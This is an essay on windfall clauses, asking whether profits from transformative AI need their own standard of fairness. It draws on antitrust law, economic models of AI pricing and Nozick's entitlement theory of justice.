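# Windfall clauses and whether the gains from transformative AI need their own standard of fairness

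## What a windfall clause is and what question of fairness it raises

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. The company makes the promise before it has any serious prospect of earning that much. If it never does, it owes little or nothing.

The fullest version of the proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Under its rough threshold, a company has a windfall when its yearly profit before tax is at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. The threshold is a share instead of a fixed sum because an amount that looks astonishing today might look modest in a much larger economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3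 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, which puts the threshold at about $1.26 trillion.

In the same proposal, a signatory is a company that has agreed to a clause, and the distributor is the body that receives the money and passes it on. The windfall function is the formula for how much a signatory owes based on its profits that year. The clause covers only money. A signatory would still decide what its AI does, and O'Keefe and colleagues left the question of who should control advanced AI to others.

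Profits of this size would require transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined the term this way in 2016 and added more concrete tests. AI would pass one of them if it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages at that time. It would pass another if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a further technology that would change the economy as much. Both tests concern what a system can bring about, so it could pass even if it was not conscious and lacked many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misunderstood the term, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

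### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed and named the windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it to illustrate what he called the common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought this principle still left room for commerce. A firm could pay its shareholders in the usual way up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute everything above it evenly among all people. Hardly any firm expects to reach such a ceiling, so signing would cost almost nothing. If many firms signed, everyone would share in the windfall, whichever of those firms earned it. Bostrom suggested that states could make a similar agreement to share any part of one country's output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

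In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants discussed in small groups which basic principles they could all accept, according to the institute's newsletter (Future of Life Institute 2017), and produced a list of 23. The shared prosperity principle in the *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute 2017) is that the wealth AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Another is close to Bostrom's own principle. Thousands of people signed the list, including leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook, but signing did not commit them to pay anything.

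Cullen O'Keefe began working on that gap as an intern at Oxford in the summer of 2018. Colleagues there liked Bostrom's idea but had done little with it, because they were unsure whether directors with duties to shareholders could lawfully make such a promise. O'Keefe concluded that they could. In a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) then insisted that the promise should be in force before any single firm has a serious chance of a windfall. Once a firm expects a windfall, the promise becomes expensive and the firm has less reason to make it.

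In their full 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues called the windfall scenario "unlikely, but not implausible", and they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause they proposed, all things considered. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe was asked why the world needs a windfall clause. He declined to say that it does, and said the clause might be one mechanism among others.

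This caution applies to the windfall clause as an instrument. The report started from the premise that the gains ought to be shared widely, which its authors hoped readers would find modest. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe acknowledged that asking how best to distribute the gains raises "deep questions of moral and political philosophy", which the project did not try to answer.

### Why anyone expects profits on this scale

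Some of the reasons concern the size of the gains. Several economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI might also replace human labour in most tasks, and the companies that sell it could then receive money that employers now spend on wages. How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace human work with automated work. If it is below 1, the two kinds of work complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, employers can move away from human work, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

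Large gains would not necessarily make any company rich, since competition could pass most of them on to customers. A windfall also requires few sellers, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is plausible. Serving one more customer costs an AI company little, which favours firms that are already large. What a system learns in one field may also help it in the next, which favours firms that work in many fields. The industry could therefore become a natural oligopoly, in which a handful of firms dominate because of how the technology works, without any misconduct. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this may not happen. If skills transfer badly between fields, a separate monopoly may emerge in each industry, and if systems come to need less data, a large stock of data will protect its owner less.

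Economists have since taken up the subject. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists income distribution among nine "Grand Challenges" for the field. The three also organised a September 2025 conference and asked the speakers to assume that the technology exists and work out what follows. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises the results. Athey and Morton found that high fixed costs, network effects and data advantages all push the industry towards concentration. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. These findings make the windfall scenario coherent, but they are not evidence that it will happen, because they assume the technology exists.

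The people who run AI companies talk about such sums openly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made with AI, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei values labour across the economy at about $60 trillion a year. He calculates that a company that supplied labour at 20% of the human cost, and had 25% of the market, would take in 5% of that, or $3 trillion.

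That figure is revenue, while the windfall mark is measured in profit. The chip designer NVIDIA's results give a rough idea of how much revenue can become profit. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income, which is close to profit before tax, of $77.5 billion, a margin of 67%. At the same margin, $3 trillion of revenue would leave about $2 trillion of profit, well over the mark, though it is far from certain that a seller of AI labour could keep such a margin against its rivals.

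A windfall remains hypothetical, but Nvidia's quarterly results put it about a quarter of the way to the 1% mark. Four such quarters would make $310 billion, or roughly 0.25% of world output. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%, and O'Keefe and colleagues could find no company in history that had reached 1%.

### Three developers

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, compete to build transformative AI. All three follow the rules of fair competition, so they do not collude, steal, deceive anyone or abuse a dominant position. Company A wins. Its yearly profits come to 2% of gross world product, about $2.5 trillion at the current size of the world economy, and belong to its shareholders.

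A's customers gain as well, because the product is worth more to them than they pay for it. Many workers lose their livelihoods, because A's systems do the same work better or more cheaply. These workers have done nothing wrong. They are willing to work and train, but by the time they learn a new skill, A's systems may have learned it too. Some of them live in countries that have no way of taxing A.

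This situation is legally ordinary. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, American antitrust law allows a company to hold a monopoly unless it obtained it by anticompetitive conduct. A also need not be much better than B or C. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei on "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the fast-growing AI companies, and B could easily have had the same idea but been three months late.

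The example deliberately involves no misconduct. If A had stolen B's research, it would be obvious what was wrong with the result. It is harder to say whether anything can be wrong with it when nobody cheated. Would A's shareholders owe something to the displaced workers, or to anyone else, and if so, why?

### Two claims that people often run together

Supporters of a windfall clause tend to make two claims at once. The first is that the rules of competition cannot settle whether the gains from AI are divided fairly. The division must also meet a distributive standard, a principle for judging how gains and losses are divided whether or not anyone broke a rule. The second is that AI needs its own principles, which do not apply to great fortunes from oil, retail or medicines.

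Someone can believe in a distributive standard without thinking AI is special. If they think extreme inequality is bad wherever it arises, they will object to A's $2.5 trillion, and would object just as much if A had made the money from a cheaper way of smelting steel. But someone who thinks profits from AI carry special obligations can't consistently judge those profits only by the rules of competition, because such obligations go beyond those rules.

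The 2020 report gives reasons of both kinds, and a rough way to sort them is to ask which would still hold if A were an oil company. Most would, including the arguments by O'Keefe and colleagues that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, that extreme inequality can lead to unrest, and that concentrated wealth brings concentrated political power. Other reasons look more particular to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues write that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the technology, and that the public has paid for much of the basic research and for educating the engineers.

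Even the argument from public money applies outside AI. American local governments that subsidise sports arenas sometimes write a windfall clause into the contract, so that the public benefits if the owners later sell the team for a very high price. It is less clear whether the argument from job loss is specific to AI. Earlier machines also put people out of work through no fault of their own, but it would be new if A's systems outdid people at every productive task, leaving displaced workers with no other job to move to.

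In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe more or less granted that the argument is not specific to AI. The interviewer suggested that a windfall clause for the industrial revolution would have left much of the world better off. O'Keefe agreed, drawing partly on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that people who did not know whether they would live in a country that industrialised early or late would probably choose a more equal division of the gains than the one that occurred.

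There are three possible answers to the question about company A:

- Fair competition is enough: A kept to the rules, so its shareholders may keep the profits, and anything they give away is generosity.
- Ordinary principles of distributive justice apply: A's profits must meet the same standard as any other vast fortune, and AI matters only because it may make the fortune larger and the losses wider.
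- AI gives rise to special claims: people have a claim on A's profits because of something about AI itself, such as the risk that everyone ran while A was building it.

A company could sign a windfall clause under any of these answers, which may be why the clause's supporters have seldom had to choose among them. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues use the language of both gifts and debts. They speak of donations, and at one point call the clause "supererogatory", meaning good beyond what duty requires. Elsewhere they write that the money could compensate people who lose their work, and that it seems appropriate for the public to "recoup" some of its investment.

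A case from their report shows why the difference matters. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium in the Belgian Congo that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. If the cheque was a gift, the company had done its part and the matter was closed. But if the company owed the money to the people of the Congo, the governor had no right to refuse it on their behalf, and the company had no right to decide alone how much to offer.

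## What fair competition distributes, and what it leaves open

Company A won by following the rules of fair competition, which govern how a company treats its rivals and customers but don't limit how much it may earn.

In the United States, the main rule for a company acting alone is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, under which no firm may "monopolize" a market. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a leading interpretation of this rule in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004). Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York State, and a 1996 statute required it to let rivals use parts of the network at a price based on cost. Rivals complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled. After regulators stepped in, Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and owed the rivals another $10 million. A law firm that was a customer of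 AT&T, one of those rivals, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, and all nine justices ruled against the law firm.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the offence has two parts. A company must have monopoly power, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge monopoly prices unless it also engages in anticompetitive conduct. The words "historic accident" matter for company A, which might have won only because B had the same idea three months late, because they mean that A does not have to show that it earned its lead.

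Scalia's reason was that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, attracts able people and leads them to take risks, which makes the economy grow. This is a good reason to let A keep enough to make the risk worth taking. It doesn't show that A deserves all of the $2.5 trillion, or that the people who lost their livelihoods have no claim to any of it, and Scalia didn't argue for either.

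The Court also declined to create a general antitrust duty to share a network with rivals, because forced sharing might discourage investment, would require judges to set prices and terms like central planners, and might lead rivals who must negotiate with each other to collude. But the 1996 statute already required Verizon to share its network. The Court called that statute much more ambitious than the antitrust laws because Congress meant it to end the local telephone monopolies. Congress had decided that the ordinary rules of competition were not enough in that industry and added a further standard. That standard was meant to increase competition, not to divide the gains differently, but *Trinko* does not prevent a legislature from adding either kind.

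European law is somewhat stricter, because the EU treaty lists unfair prices as one way a dominant company can abuse its position. But the offence still depends on what the company charges, so a company with very low costs and billions of customers could make a windfall at prices that nobody would call unfair.

### Why antitrust enforcement might not reach a windfall

In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues considered the objection that society should rely on antitrust law instead of a windfall clause. They agreed that breaking up very large companies, as governments have done before, would reduce the need for a clause. But American law permits a monopoly won without misconduct, and they thought the clause would be most useful in that case.

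A government could still regulate such a monopoly afterwards, for example by controlling its prices. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause might make this less necessary, since the public would already share in the profits, or easier, since the company would have less money to spend on politics. They also note a drawback that supporters of both policies should take seriously. Once the public receives part of the profits, any regulation that weakens the monopoly also shrinks the public's share, so citizens would have to decide whether they want the regulation or the profits more.

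How likely this situation is depends on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion a year and running it costs 50 cents per task. One company that handles 10 billion tasks a year spends $15 billion, or $1.50 per task. If two companies each train a model and split the customers equally, each spends $12.5 billion on 5 billion tasks, or $2.50 per task. Splitting up the single company would raise costs. If the two halves then competed by cutting prices towards 50 cents, neither would earn back what it spent on training, and one would probably give up, leaving a monopoly again without any misconduct.

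Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the AI industry is concentrated but that no company has a monopoly in models. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find concentration at several layers. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, and many applications depend on a few large models. Established companies also control much of the data and many of the channels for reaching users, such as mobile operating systems and office software. An excellent new model might therefore still struggle to find customers.

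The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. These three shares alone give 2,770. But Menlo put OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic at 12% only two years earlier, and the leader in a settled natural monopoly would not lose nearly half its share that fast.

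Barnett (2026) is more optimistic. Large AI platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers, and developers usually work with several platforms, which makes it harder for any platform to shut others out. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. Athey and Scott Morton also recognise some of these pressures. Models that anyone can download may hold prices down, and China's DeepSeek showed how hard it is to stop others from catching up.

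The current evidence fits a small group of rivals who still take customers from each other. It is a weaker guide to transformative AI, since training costs could rise until only one company can afford them. The windfall could also go to a supplier of the model companies. Nvidia's high profit margin suggests that much of the industry's market power in 2026 lies in chips.

### Pledges that competitors make together

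A windfall clause between one company and a charitable trust raises few questions of competition law. But companies might sign only if their rivals do too, in which case they may need to agree on the clause among themselves. Courts are more suspicious of agreements between competitors than of one company's conduct, and in *Trinko* Scalia called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust".

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines this case under European law. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition between companies, including foreign companies that do business in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A contract with a trust falls outside the article as long as the trust does not itself sell goods or services. But if competitors promise each other that they will all sign, their "agreement to agree" could fall within it, even if it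 is informal. Any breach would occur when they made the agreement, even if no windfall ever came.

Giving money away does not in itself restrict competition, but Hua and Belfield worry that a signatory might hold back sales or research to keep its profits below the threshold. The strength of this temptation depends on the formula. If a company owes a percentage only of the profit above the threshold, it keeps part of every further dollar and has reason to go on earning. If crossing the threshold triggered a charge on all its profits, it might do better to stop just short. Even under the first formula, a company may hold back to avoid the political attention that a declared windfall would bring, or because it fears that investors will move to competitors that have not signed.

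To find a breach, regulators would have to show that reduced competition was both likely and more than trivial. They could easily show that it was more than trivial if the largest technology companies took part. Showing that it was likely would be hard, because they would need solid evidence about how companies would behave in a situation none has yet faced. Hua and Belfield therefore rate the risk as low. They advise companies to sign separately if they can, to use a gradual formula, and to commit in their articles of association to carrying out the clause in good faith. They also warn that a trust holding shares in several signatories could end up coordinating them, unless its powers are narrow or each company pays into a separate fund.

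American law on cooperation between competitors was unsettled in late 2026. The FTC and the Justice Department, which share antitrust enforcement, had published joint guidelines in 2000. The agencies withdrew these at the end of the previous administration and opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They were still working on the new guidance in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts what it should cover (*The Prompt*, 2026).

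AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration called the request "moat-digging," which implies that the companies want protection from new rivals. In September, plaintiffs accused four of the companies of already having agreed to slow down together, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026)).

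A joint slowdown and a joint windfall pledge are quite different in law. Companies that slow down together directly limit what customers can buy, whereas companies that promise to give away part of their profits can still compete as hard as before. A ruling against a slowdown would therefore not settle whether a pledge is legal, but it might make company lawyers nervous about any joint promise. A pledge that also had terms about pace or output would face the same objection as a slowdown.

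### What competition gives away through prices

Competition affects who gets the profits, but it also benefits buyers. A's customers, for example, pay less than the product is worth to them, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. When rivals copy an invention and undercut each other, more of its value goes to buyers and less to the inventor.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), used data on productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, most of its benefits will spread without a windfall clause, and a dispute about A's profits will concern only a small part of the total.

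This is probably the best argument for leaving the matter to competition, but the estimate is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, many of which rivals could copy. A's windfall would be hard to fit into that pattern. A earns 2% of gross world product. If that were only 2.2% of the value its AI created, that value would equal about 90% of gross world product every year. Perhaps transformative AI will be worth that much. If not, A must be keeping a far larger share than innovators usually have, as one would expect of a company that few others can copy.

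In a 2021 paper on AI and growth, Nordhaus described a model in which capital eventually receives almost all income. Labour's income still grows very fast, so workers become richer. Athey and Scott Morton question whether the higher income would help workers if what capital produces stays expensive.

They built a model to find out. In it, a country has no AI industry and buys AI from a foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit and an access fee for each firm that adopts the technology. The country has two sectors. In one of them, firms that adopt AI stop using unskilled labour altogether, and the displaced workers have to look for jobs in the other, where their arrival pushes wages down. Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's welfare with AI to its welfare without AI by multiplying three ratios:

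W(AI) / W(0) = [m(0) / m(AI)]^α × [F / (F + φ)]^(α/(σ−1)) × Y(AI) / Y(0)

- The first ratio concerns costs. Here m is the cost of producing one unit in the sector that uses AI, and α is the share of their income that people spend on its goods. If AI makes production cheaper, this ratio is above 1.
- The second concerns variety. F is the fixed cost of setting up a firm, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. An access fee means fewer firms and less choice, so it pulls the ratio below 1.
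- The third is national income, Y. It falls if wages fall and the fees go abroad.

If the supplier charges a competitive price, costs fall a lot, variety does not fall, and the country as a whole usually gains. Unskilled workers typically still lose, because their wages fall as they crowd into the other sector. A monopolist tends to raise its fees until firms are only just willing to adopt the technology, so the fees absorb most of the savings even though the technology is just as productive. As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.5, σ is 3, unit costs fall by 15%, the access fee is a quarter of the cost of setting up a firm, and national income falls by 10%. The three ratios are then about 1.08, 0.95 and 0.90, and the country ends up about 8% worse off than without AI.

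In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a higher price for AI mostly does not lead firms to keep more workers, because firms either adopt AI fully or not at all. Once they have adopted it, a slightly higher fee makes goods more expensive without bringing any jobs back. Workers lose once when AI replaces them and again when the supplier raises its price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Higher fees may still raise unskilled wages in some cases, such as when the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. Capping only one of the supplier's two fees may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other.

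These results come from a theoretical model, not measurements, and they depend on the profits leaving the country. Athey and Scott Morton suggest the model may also roughly describe a country with its own AI companies, if the profits go to a few owners and do not circulate widely. In both cases, the 2.2% figure is a poor guide. The share of the gains that competition passes on to others depends on how much competition there is, and countries that can't tax A may also be unable to do much about its prices.

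### Companies that set prices for social ends

A company with little competition could still cut its prices to benefit humanity, instead of earning a windfall and then donating it. Schnidman and Korinek compare these options in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies* and find that low prices create more welfare than large profits do.

For example, suppose 100 million people could use an AI service that costs $20 a year per person to provide, and the value they place on it is spread evenly between nothing and $100. A profit-maximising company would charge $60. At that price, 40 million people buy the service, the company makes $1.6 billion, and its customers gain $0.8 billion in value beyond what they pay. If it charges $20 instead, 80 million people buy the service and gain $3.2 billion. So even if the company charged $60 and gave away all its profit, the total gain would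 be only $2.4 billion. The difference is what the 40 million people who value the service at between $20 and $60 would have gained at the lower price. At $60 they go without it, and a later donation can't recover that loss.

Schnidman and Korinek also find that a developer can distribute the benefits by charging different prices according to need, for instance less in poor countries. This only works if customers in low-price countries cannot easily resell to customers in high-price ones, though resale should be easier to prevent with an AI service tied to an account than with pills or textbooks. They also find that the developer can give research and investment priority over consumption, which raises welfare by making the economy grow faster. These two policies can conflict, because the laboratories and firms that would be served first are mostly in rich countries. Schnidman and Korinek add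 that the developer must give particular attention to safety, which competitive markets would underprovide.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, go further and derive a formula for the price itself. They begin with Lerner's rule, a standard result about how a monopolist maximises its profit:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of providing one more unit, so the left-hand side is the margin as a share of the price. ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, the margin is a third of the price, and the price is 50% above marginal cost. When customers can go elsewhere more easily, ε is higher and the company can charge less.

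For a company with social aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with M, which combines its different motives. In slightly simplified notation:

M = 1 − μ + μ × Σ g(n/q) + λ × Σ (1/w)(n/q)

Each part pushes the price up or down:

- The 1 stands for profit. With nothing else in the formula, the company follows Lerner's rule.
- μ is the weight the company puts on the welfare of households. It lowers the price, because cheaper AI reaches more users and makes the economy more productive.
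- The third part is about inequality. For each household, n is the labour it supplies in the job that AI can do, and q is the amount of such work that AI does. The weight g is positive for poor households and negative for rich ones. This part raises the price if AI competes mainly with poor workers and lowers it if AI competes mainly with rich ones.
- The last part is about disruption to jobs, and λ is how much the company minds it. It counts only households whose wages have fallen below their original level, w. Dividing by w means that the loss of a given sum counts for more if the worker was badly paid. This part can only raise the price.

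A company worried about jobs charges more for AI because a higher price reduces its use, so the workers who compete with it take smaller pay cuts and have more time to move to other work. This concern fades as people leave the affected jobs and AI does more of the work, shrinking n/q towards zero.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American occupations, using census survey data from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they imagined an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a person. They assumed an elasticity of 3 and that 4% of workers would leave the occupation each year, so half would be gone after about 17 years. They derived the weights for rich and poor households from how progressive the American tax system is. They set μ at 0.5, meaning the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, and gave disruption a similar weight. The table shows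 how far above cost each type of company would set its price.

| What the company values | At launch | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit, efficiency and equality | about 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid jobs | 20% |
| Profit and stable jobs | above 32%, highest for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| All of these | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |

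Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI company with market power can help most by not using it, except perhaps in the first few years. By their figures, with an elasticity of 3 and no human competitors left, cutting the markup from 50% to 20% would cost the company about 22% of its profit and nearly double the amount it sells. Buyers would gain almost $4 for every $1 of profit the company gave up, whereas recipients of a donation gain $1 for every $1 donated.

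They also reject the common proposal to protect workers by taxing AI. A company with market power already sells less AI than it would under competition, which protects workers at the expense of consumers. A tax would raise the price further but give workers little extra protection.

The concern for equality changes prices surprisingly little, partly because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. Cashiers are among the worst-paid 5% of occupations, but the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households earn no wages. Keeping AI expensive is therefore a bad way to help the poorest households. Even when Lehr and Restrepo had the company put ten times as much weight on inequality, its markups for low-paid jobs rose by only about one percentage point.

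In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a higher price for AI always gives some help to the workers it competes with, because AI and people supply the same work and the price of AI sets the wage. But in Athey and Scott Morton's model, the jobs have already gone and a higher price mostly adds to the harm. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether employers replace people gradually or all at once. Both imply that prices should be close to cost in the long run, so the case for a company charging more to help workers is weak beyond the short run.

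Lehr and Restrepo's exercise automates one occupation at a time, which is a weakness when applying it to a windfall clause. In it, the damage fades because people find other work. If AI took over most occupations at once, there might be little other work to find, and the losses would last much longer than the formula allows. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses.

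### What low prices cannot do

Low prices don't replace a lost income. If A's technology halved the price of everything, a person with $40,000 a year could buy twice as much as before. Someone whose income fell from $40,000 to $10,000 could buy half as much, and someone with no income could buy nothing. Consumers may gain many times more in total than displaced workers lose, but that won't make up the workers' losses unless someone transfers some of the gain to them. Competition has no mechanism for doing this, and antitrust law doesn't supply one, since people often lose their jobs to better products without anyone breaking a rule. Whether anyone owes displaced workers compensation is a separate question.

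Low prices also help people in proportion to what they can buy. If AI made everything 20% cheaper, a household that spends $100,000 a year would save $20,000, and one that spends $5,000 would save $1,000. Lower prices for poor countries would narrow this gap but not close it, because even a low price is too high for someone with no money. And as Athey and Scott Morton point out, services that AI does not make more productive can become more expensive when national income rises, and poor households have to buy some of those too.

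Lehr and Restrepo's formula leads to a similar conclusion from the company's side. When they add progressive taxes to the model, the company has less reason to worry about inequality and disruption, because taxes already offset part of the losses. If taxes removed all income differences, both concerns would drop out of the formula, and the company could set its price based only on profit and efficiency. The case for cheap AI is therefore strongest where people who lose their wages have another source of income.

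## Whether a fair contest makes its result just

Company A won fairly, and many workers lost their livelihoods because of it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies Aristotle's distinction between corrective and distributive justice to AI. Corrective justice deals with wrongful gains and losses, as when a thief has to return stolen goods. Distributive justice deals with how wealth, honour and opportunities are divided. Company A has wronged nobody, so any claim the workers have must be one of distributive justice.

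The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *Rules and Justice*, distinguish just conduct, which people judge by existing rules, from the justice of the rules themselves. A's conduct was just by assumption, and the dispute is about whether that is enough to make the result just. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people's holdings are just if they acquired them in the right way. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market outcomes are neither just nor unjust. John Rawls thought a fair process could make its result just, but only if the surrounding institutions were just too.

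### Just steps from a just start

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from three principles:

- Acquisition: how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before.
- Transfer: how people may pass on what they own, for example by sale or gift but not through theft or fraud.
- Rectification: what people must do about past breaches of the other two principles.

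A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have under these principles. In Nozick's words, "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares this to a proof, in which valid steps lead from true premises to a true conclusion. But the steps must actually have happened, so a thief isn't entitled to the loot merely because the victims might have given it away freely.

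Under most other theories of justice, whether a distribution is just depends either on whether it fits a pattern, such as to each according to need, merit or effort, or only on who has how much. If the owners of A and the owners of B swapped fortunes overnight, the new distribution would be as just as the old one under a theory based only on the amounts. Nozick found it implausible that how people acquired their holdings should make no difference.

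Nozick's best-known argument asks readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution they think just. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. Over a season, a million people come to watch, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on him. Everyone who stayed at home still has what they had before. If nobody has grounds to complain, Nozick argues, the new distribution is just, even though it no longer fits the original pattern. To preserve that pattern, a government would have to keep forbidding such exchanges or taking away the proceeds.

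A makes a yearly profit of $2.5 trillion, about $300 for every person alive, from customers who pay willingly. But nobody in Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example loses a job. A displaced worker keeps a house and savings but loses a salary. Nozick could answer that people have no right to their future customers, and that a baker whose customers go to a better bakery has no claim against the new baker. Most people accept this about bakeries, but the Chamberlain example does not support the broader view that lost prospects never give anyone a claim, even when a large part of the population loses them at once.

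The example also begins from a distribution that everyone agrees is just. In the case of the three developers, only the race is assumed to be fair. A's investors may have inherited money made through slavery, fraud or the forcible exclusion of competitors, all of which Nozick lists as injustices. He asks what people who benefit from such wrongs owe to those who are worse off because of them, and says he knows of no thorough treatment of the question. His theory therefore shows only that A's profits would be just if the holdings behind them were.

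Nozick also held that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", because taking the earnings of five hours' work is like making someone work five hours for others. He extends the objection to seizing profits, but it applies poorly to a windfall. If A had 10,000 employees who each worked 3,000 hours a year, its profit after salaries would be about $83,000 per hour worked. Most of this would go to shareholders who did none of the work. They may have worked for the money they invested, but a tax on returns far above what was needed to persuade them to invest does not seem to take any hours from them.

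None of this counts against a windfall clause. Nozick complains that other theories of justice consider only who should receive things and ignore the right to give. A company that promises to give away part of its profits, with its shareholders' agreement, is using that right. Nozick would object only if someone forced the company to make the promise.

Bader and Meadowcroft report in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that philosophers have "almost universally rejected" Nozick's theory, including those who share many of his conclusions. They add that most of the discussion consists of attempts to answer him, especially his Wilt Chamberlain argument.

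### What the winner may not take

Nozick's own theory limits what A may own. He takes the limit from John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that anyone who claims an unowned thing must leave "enough and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick shows that a strict reading of this proviso would rule out permanent property. The last person to fence off a piece of land leaves nothing for the next, so that claim is invalid. But then the second-to-last person left nothing that others could validly claim, so that claim is invalid too, and so on back to the first. Nozick therefore chooses a weaker version, under which people may lose the chance to claim part of a resource as long as losing the use of it doesn't leave them worse off. An owner who would otherwise breach the proviso may compensate those who would be worse off.

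Under Nozick's proviso, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he became the only owner because all the other holes dried up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people can still get the chemicals and would have had no drug without him.

A resembles the researcher if it built its system from chips, electricity and published research that others could also obtain. If it had bought nearly all the world's advanced chips, it would be closer to the owner of the water hole, because Nozick applies the proviso to purchases too. He thinks one buyer would almost never acquire that much, since the price of what is left rises as the buyer acquires more.

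A's profits are harder to defend if they depend on patents. An inventor who keeps others from using an invention takes nothing from people who would never have had it, but does take from anyone who would have invented it independently. Nozick concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own work, and that patents should last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the same discovery. B was three months behind, so by this test A could shut out its rivals for about three months, long enough to earn some $625 billion at its yearly rate. If patents then protected A for another 19 years or more, most of its profits would depend on a right that Nozick would not grant. But if B is free to sell and can't win customers away from A, Nozick has no objection to A's profits, however long they last.

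He also rules out the workers' most obvious complaint, because the proviso doesn't cover losses from competition. A does not breach it by selling a cheaper substitute for their labour. The workers might do better to complain about the whole system of property. Nozick considers whether that system leaves people worse off if they arrive too late to claim anything. He answers with the usual benefits of private property, such as higher output, more experiments, and a variety of employers for people whom some would not hire. But he admits that it is hard to say what the system should be compared with, and leaves that question open.

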